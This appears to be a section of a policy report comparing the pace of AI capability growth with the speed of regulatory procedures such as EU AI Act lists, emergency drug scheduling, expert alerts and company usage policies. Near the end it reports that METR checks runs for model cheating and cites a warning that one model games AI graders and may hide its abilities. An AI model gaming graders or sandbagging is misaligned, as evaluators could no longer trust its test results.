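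Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, rose even more abruptly. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than people typically need. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score of any leading model was 0.51% at the test's launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

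Most of the rise therefore came between July and September. An annual review with data ending in July would have described models that could barely play these games, and would have been badly out of date before it was finished.

### Why task length is a poor measure of harm

A 19-fold increase in task length doesn't mean 19 times as much harm. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the result. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, which are more like ordinary work.

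Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

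The gap between tests and real work can be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI and Google data on internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those observed at Google. The task lengths observed at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

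Harm from a particular misuse may also rise sharply over a few doublings of a model's time horizon and then level off. If an attack on a company's network takes an expert 20 hours, a model with a five-hour time horizon will usually fail at it, one with a 20-hour horizon will succeed about half the time, and one with an 80-hour horizon will usually succeed. Two more doublings, to 320 hours, add little danger from that attack because the model could already carry it out.

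Some harms don't require AI that can complete long tasks. In 2019, when AI could do very little independent work, an app could already turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The damage has grown since then largely because the tools became cheaper and easier to find.

How fast a danger grows also depends on the type of task. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the faster gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Hacking partly meets that condition, since a program can check whether an attack gained access. It is much harder to check whether a model has led a lonely person into dependence over several months, so officials should probably expect the danger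 from hacking to grow faster.

The growth figures are therefore most useful as a reason to be cautious about old evidence. A test result from 17 months ago comes from much weaker models than today's, whether or not the increase in capability has led to more harm.

### Where lists and thresholds need speed

New uses make a list of dangerous uses outdated, but better models rarely do. How much time institutions have to update the list depends on how quickly a new use spreads.

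Suppose a new kind of AI fraud has 100 victims in its first month and the monthly number doubles every three months. If a ban stops it after five months, about 840 people will have lost money. The total is about 4,500 after 11 months and about 38,700 after 20. Most of the benefit of acting sooner comes from preventing the fraud in the last few months, when it is most common. A 19-fold improvement in the models' programming ability in the meantime would make little difference to these victims.

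Institutions that keep a list most need to be fast at noticing a dangerous use and agreeing to add it. The EU's deepfake ban took 11 months, even though a suitable bill was already under negotiation.

A capability threshold needs fewer changes to its text, but someone has to test every important new model, and the company's release date sets the deadline. On 22 September, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released two more models 48 days later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

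The table compares the delays described in earlier sections with this gap of about seven weeks.

| Procedure | Time | Releases at seven-week intervals | Growth in task length if it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's access to Opus 5.5 before release | 2 weeks | 0.3 | 1.1-fold | 1.05-fold |
| Objection period for an addition to Annex III | 3–6 months | 2–4 | 1.7- to 2.8-fold | 1.3- to 1.8-fold |
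| EU deepfake ban, from outcry to application | 11 months | 7 | 6.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Novichok amendment, from proposal to entry into force | 20 months | 12–13 | 32-fold | 7-fold |
| New Wassenaar control, from proposal to American exporters | 14–30 months | 9–19 | 11- to 181-fold | 4- to 20-fold |

Only the pre-release test is fast enough to finish between one model release and the next. The legislative procedures are all too slow for approving or restricting individual models, and no sensible law would use them for that. Lawmakers can use them to decide which abilities matter and who must test for them, and leave the decision about each model to an authority that can act within days.

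Existing tests cover much less than a regulator would need. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. It looked only at how the model might speed up AI research, and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A regulator with a list of four or five dangers would have needed several such tests in the same two weeks.

Testing a model just before public release may also be too late for some dangers. A company can use a new model internally for weeks before customers see it, and a model that speeds up AI research has that effect inside the company. Tests for that danger have to be finished before widespread internal use begins.

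Thresholds also have a slower problem, because the tests behind them stop giving reliable results as models improve. METR introduced a larger set of tasks on 29 January 2026. By 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the set had too few long tasks. The replacement came in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. The January set had been usable at the top of its range for just over three months, and its replacement took about six months more to arrive. Any law that names a particular test will need a way to replace it at least once a year.

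Compute thresholds require the least speed from institutions for each model, because an official can check a developer's compute calculation in an afternoon. Officials still have to revise the threshold, though they can do so less often than they replace tests.

Lists mainly need institutions to amend them quickly, while thresholds mainly need quick testing, but these needs overlap. The EU's ban on sexual image generators is a list entry, yet an authority must test each system's safeguards to apply it. And a threshold framework that leaves manipulation off its list of dangers can't cover it until somebody amends that list.

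### Emergency listings

American drug law has the longest record of emergency listing. Since 1984 the Attorney General has been able to put a substance in Schedule I temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", and delegates this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Officials must weigh eight factors for a normal listing, including the scientific evidence on the drug's effects, but only three for an emergency listing: the history and current pattern of abuse, the extent of abuse, and the risk to public health. The DEA must give at least 30 days' notice before issuing an emergency order. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by a year while it works on a permanent listing.

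The procedure is fast once officials decide to use it. For the opioid isotonitazene, the DEA gave notice on 18 June 2020 and issued the order nine weeks later, on 20 August. But the drug had been spreading since about 2019, so officials took much longer to recognize the problem than to act on it.

Acting quickly also led to a well-known reversal. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would use the emergency procedure for the two main active compounds in kratom, a plant many people take for pain or to get off opioids. Users protested, members of Congress objected, and about six weeks later the agency withdrew the plan to ask for public comments. The notice period served as a very short consultation, without which kratom users would have been committing a federal crime before anyone had consulted them.

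Britain limits the harm a mistaken order can do by making its temporary drug orders milder than permanent controls. An order can ban the supply of a new drug for up to a year, but possessing the drug for personal use is not an offence. The government first used the power in April 2012, for methoxetamine, a drug similar to ketamine, and made the control permanent the following February.

An emergency power for AI could let the Commission suspend the marketing of a new kind of system for six months while Parliament and the Council considered a permanent entry on the list of prohibited practices. Providers would have to stop selling the system, but nobody would face the AI Act's highest fines for having sold it before, and users would commit no offence. The Commission has no such power over prohibited practices now, and its additions to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, take effect only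 after the objection period.

Other EU laws have an urgency procedure that removes this wait. Under the dual-use regulation, for example, the Commission can urgently withdraw a destination from certain general export licences. The withdrawal applies at once, and Parliament or the Council can object afterwards. Adding the same procedure to the AI Act would save three to six months when the Commission adds a new high-risk use. It would not shorten the months that the Commission takes to gather evidence, or bring forward duties that don't start until December 2027.

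### Expert alerts

Article 90 of the AI Act gives the AI Office a way to notice dangerous models sooner. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or thinks that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons.

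The Commission can then demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It could already do most of this on its own initiative, so the main effect of the alert is that more people are looking for risks. Researchers outside government may well be the first to hear that a small distilled model is unusually good at hacking.

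The alert mechanism has almost no track record, because the Commission's powers to enforce the duties on these models began only in August 2026. One evident weakness is that the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to respond, so an alert can shorten recognition lag without shortening decision lag. A duty to answer an alert within, say, 30 days would work like the time limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

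The panel's alerts also cover only models, so it has no equivalent power to warn that a new use belongs on Annex III, where the EU's delays in recognizing dangerous uses have done the most damage. When respondents to the Commission's consultation raised AI-generated nude images, the Commission had no obligation to reply quickly.

### Automatic changes, expiry dates and reviews

A law can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Under American merger law, for example, companies must notify the government of deals above a certain value. Congress set that value at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for more than two decades, so inflation brought in deals that were smaller and smaller in real terms. Congress raised the figure to $50 million from 2001 and, from 2005, tied it to the size of the economy. Officials have recalculated it every year since, and it reached $126.4 million in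 2025 without another vote.

This works because the government already publishes a trustworthy figure for the size of the economy. Nobody publishes one for the efficiency of AI training. Suppose a law halved its compute threshold every eight months, matching Epoch AI's central estimate of how long the compute needed for a given performance takes to halve. After five years the threshold would be 181 times lower. If the true halving time were five months, at the fast end of Epoch AI's range, the threshold should have fallen 4,096-fold, so it would be about 23 times too high. If the true time were 14 months, it would be about nine times too low.

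A fixed number would have been worse in all three cases, so an imperfect formula is still an improvement if the aim is to keep covering models of the same strength. Officials would need the power to correct the formula. Automatic adjustment can't keep a list of uses up to date, because new uses can't be found with a formula.

Expiry dates force a decision, but the outcome depends on what happens if nobody acts. The American entry on satellite-image software lapsed, whereas Congress kept extending the order on fentanyl variants because letting it expire would have made a dangerous class of drugs easier to sell. An expiry date can therefore remove a control that still matters to someone but has no sponsor, while possibly leaving in place one that politicians are afraid to drop.

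The Commission's power to amend Annex III has the opposite default. It runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. This keeps the power from lapsing through neglect, but nobody has to show that it has been useful.

In May 2024, EU governments also called for further analysis of an act that would allow the "temporary introduction of new items" to the EU export control list, according to CSIS. Temporary entries were attractive because they could take effect while Russia blocked permanent ones in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

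Scheduled reviews demand the least of institutions, since they only require someone to look. Under the AI Act, the Commission reviews the lists every year but has to review Annex III's area headings only every four years. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and about 4,000-fold in four. Even if it doubles every seven months, it grows about 116-fold in four years. A four-year cycle is far too slow to be the main way of noticing a new area of danger, though the Commission can propose adding one earlier.

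The first annual review came late, so the interval set in law doesn't reliably show how often reviews will happen. Having no schedule can be much worse, as with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which went decades without a systematic review. A review would be more useful if the European Commission had to publish its evidence as it arrived, for example every quarter, and then decide by a fixed date. The Commission's AI Office must also develop a method for assessing the risk of new systems, with outside participation. Agreeing on that method in advance could avoid an argument about how to assess risk each time someone suggests a new entry.

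### Company usage policies

AI companies also list forbidden uses in the usage policies that customers accept. A company can change its policy in weeks or even overnight, because nobody else has to agree. In August 2025 Anthropic announced more detailed bans on using its models for hacking, and they took effect a month later.

An AI company can enforce a change to its list of banned uses immediately, by closing accounts or filtering requests on its own servers. It can also build restrictions into a product before release. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, to everyone, while organisations with beneficial projects in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. No public authority has a procedure that could have sorted users this way by release day.

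The same freedom lets a company weaken its list just as fast. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy without announcing the change, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. The public learned of the change because The Intercept noticed it two days later. A government that wanted to remove a practice from the AI Act's prohibitions would have to propose a law and win two votes.

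Usage policies also bind only a company's own customers. A fraudster whose account is closed can move to a competitor or download a model, so these policies work well as a first response to a new misuse but not as a permanent one. They give officials time to act, but that time is useful only if officials know about the misuse, which companies are often the first to see. If companies had to report new patterns of serious misuse to an authority, even those their policies already ban, the state would learn of them sooner.

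Lawmakers could also make quiet deletions harder. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain significant changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days. Under a similar rule for usage policies, companies could still change their lists, but the public would no longer depend on journalists comparing versions of a web page to learn about the changes.

### What speed costs

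Fast procedures concentrate power. The DEA's emergency orders create crimes that carry long prison sentences, without a vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991, in *Touby v. United States*, partly because Congress had set limits on it. The Court also noted that defendants could challenge an order at their own trial. A similar power over AI would need, at a minimum, published reasons, a short maximum duration and a prompt appeal to a court. A provider that has to stop selling its only product can go bankrupt in six months, so an appeal that takes a year could come too late.

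Consultation is harder to shorten, and the best argument for keeping it is the flaw that security researchers spotted in the intrusion-software entry. But consultation accounts for little of the delay in the cases above. The Commission's public consultation on its lists took up six weeks of the more than 21 months before the review appeared. Governments took 226 days after the Salisbury poisoning to file a formal proposal on Novichoks, and they were not consulting chemical companies during that time. Institutions could act much faster by cutting the waiting between steps, without shortening consultation.

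Accuracy is the more serious worry for thresholds, because a hurried test can be wrong by a wide margin. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the setup preserved its reasoning between steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

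Outsiders can produce the same jump after a model is on sale. Sol scored 13.33% on the public version of the games. Zeng and colleagues raised that to 95.35% without changing the model, using software that made it write each game's rules as a program and test them. If a law had required safeguards for models scoring above 50%, Sol would not have needed them based on an ordinary test, but would have exceeded the threshold as soon as someone built better software around it.

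*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch. A research organisation can correct its figures a week later, but a regulator that had blocked or cleared a release based on the original figures would find it harder to correct its decision.

Testing with several setups is an affordable partial remedy. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's standard run and $19,000 on the other, far less than it costs to train a leading model. An authority could require both runs and base its decision on the higher result. It should also repeat the test after release, when better software appears.

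Copying also shortens the time a decision stays useful. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and anyone can download the program and run it offline. This free program passed 70% about three months after the first leading model passed 60%, though the scores are not strictly comparable because the competition's rules differed from those for commercial models. If dangerous abilities spread at a similar rate, restricting the first model gives defenders only a few months to prepare.

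### Who does the work

METR needs at least one to two weeks to fully measure one model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 runs should finish in a day, but staff also have to set up the model, repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated, with several people reviewing each suspicious run. Spending more on computers therefore would not make the tests much faster. The staff's work may be growing, since Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at giving AI graders what they reward, and may also hide what it can do.

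METR says it skips some models because it lacks capacity. When it last updated its page, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published time horizon. An authority whose approval companies need could not skip models the way a voluntary evaluator can.

The number of staff required depends heavily on the threshold the law uses as its first filter. Suppose one team needs two weeks to test a model for one danger, and the law names four dangers. The threshold that GovAI examined, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, would capture about 15 new models a year. Testing them would take 120 team-weeks, or roughly three teams. If a fixed threshold captured 100 models a year instead, the authority would need 800 team-weeks, or about 17 teams, and would probably skimp on each test.

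Releases also come in clusters, so an authority staffed for the average workload would fall behind in a busy month. It would then have to delay harmless products or approve models without proper review. Companies could help by giving notice of planned releases, as they already must under the AI Act when they expect to cross the compute threshold.

List-making needs different people, who can read complaints, court cases and incident reports, talk to doctors and teachers, and recognise when 40 strange stories describe the same new use. Most of them don't need to know how to run a model, and they would be much easier to hire because AI companies don't compete for them.

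The AI Act requires the Commission to produce two reports by 2 August 2028, one on whether national authorities have enough money, technical resources and staff, and one on whether the AI Office needs more of these. A company that releases a model every seven weeks would release 12 more before then.
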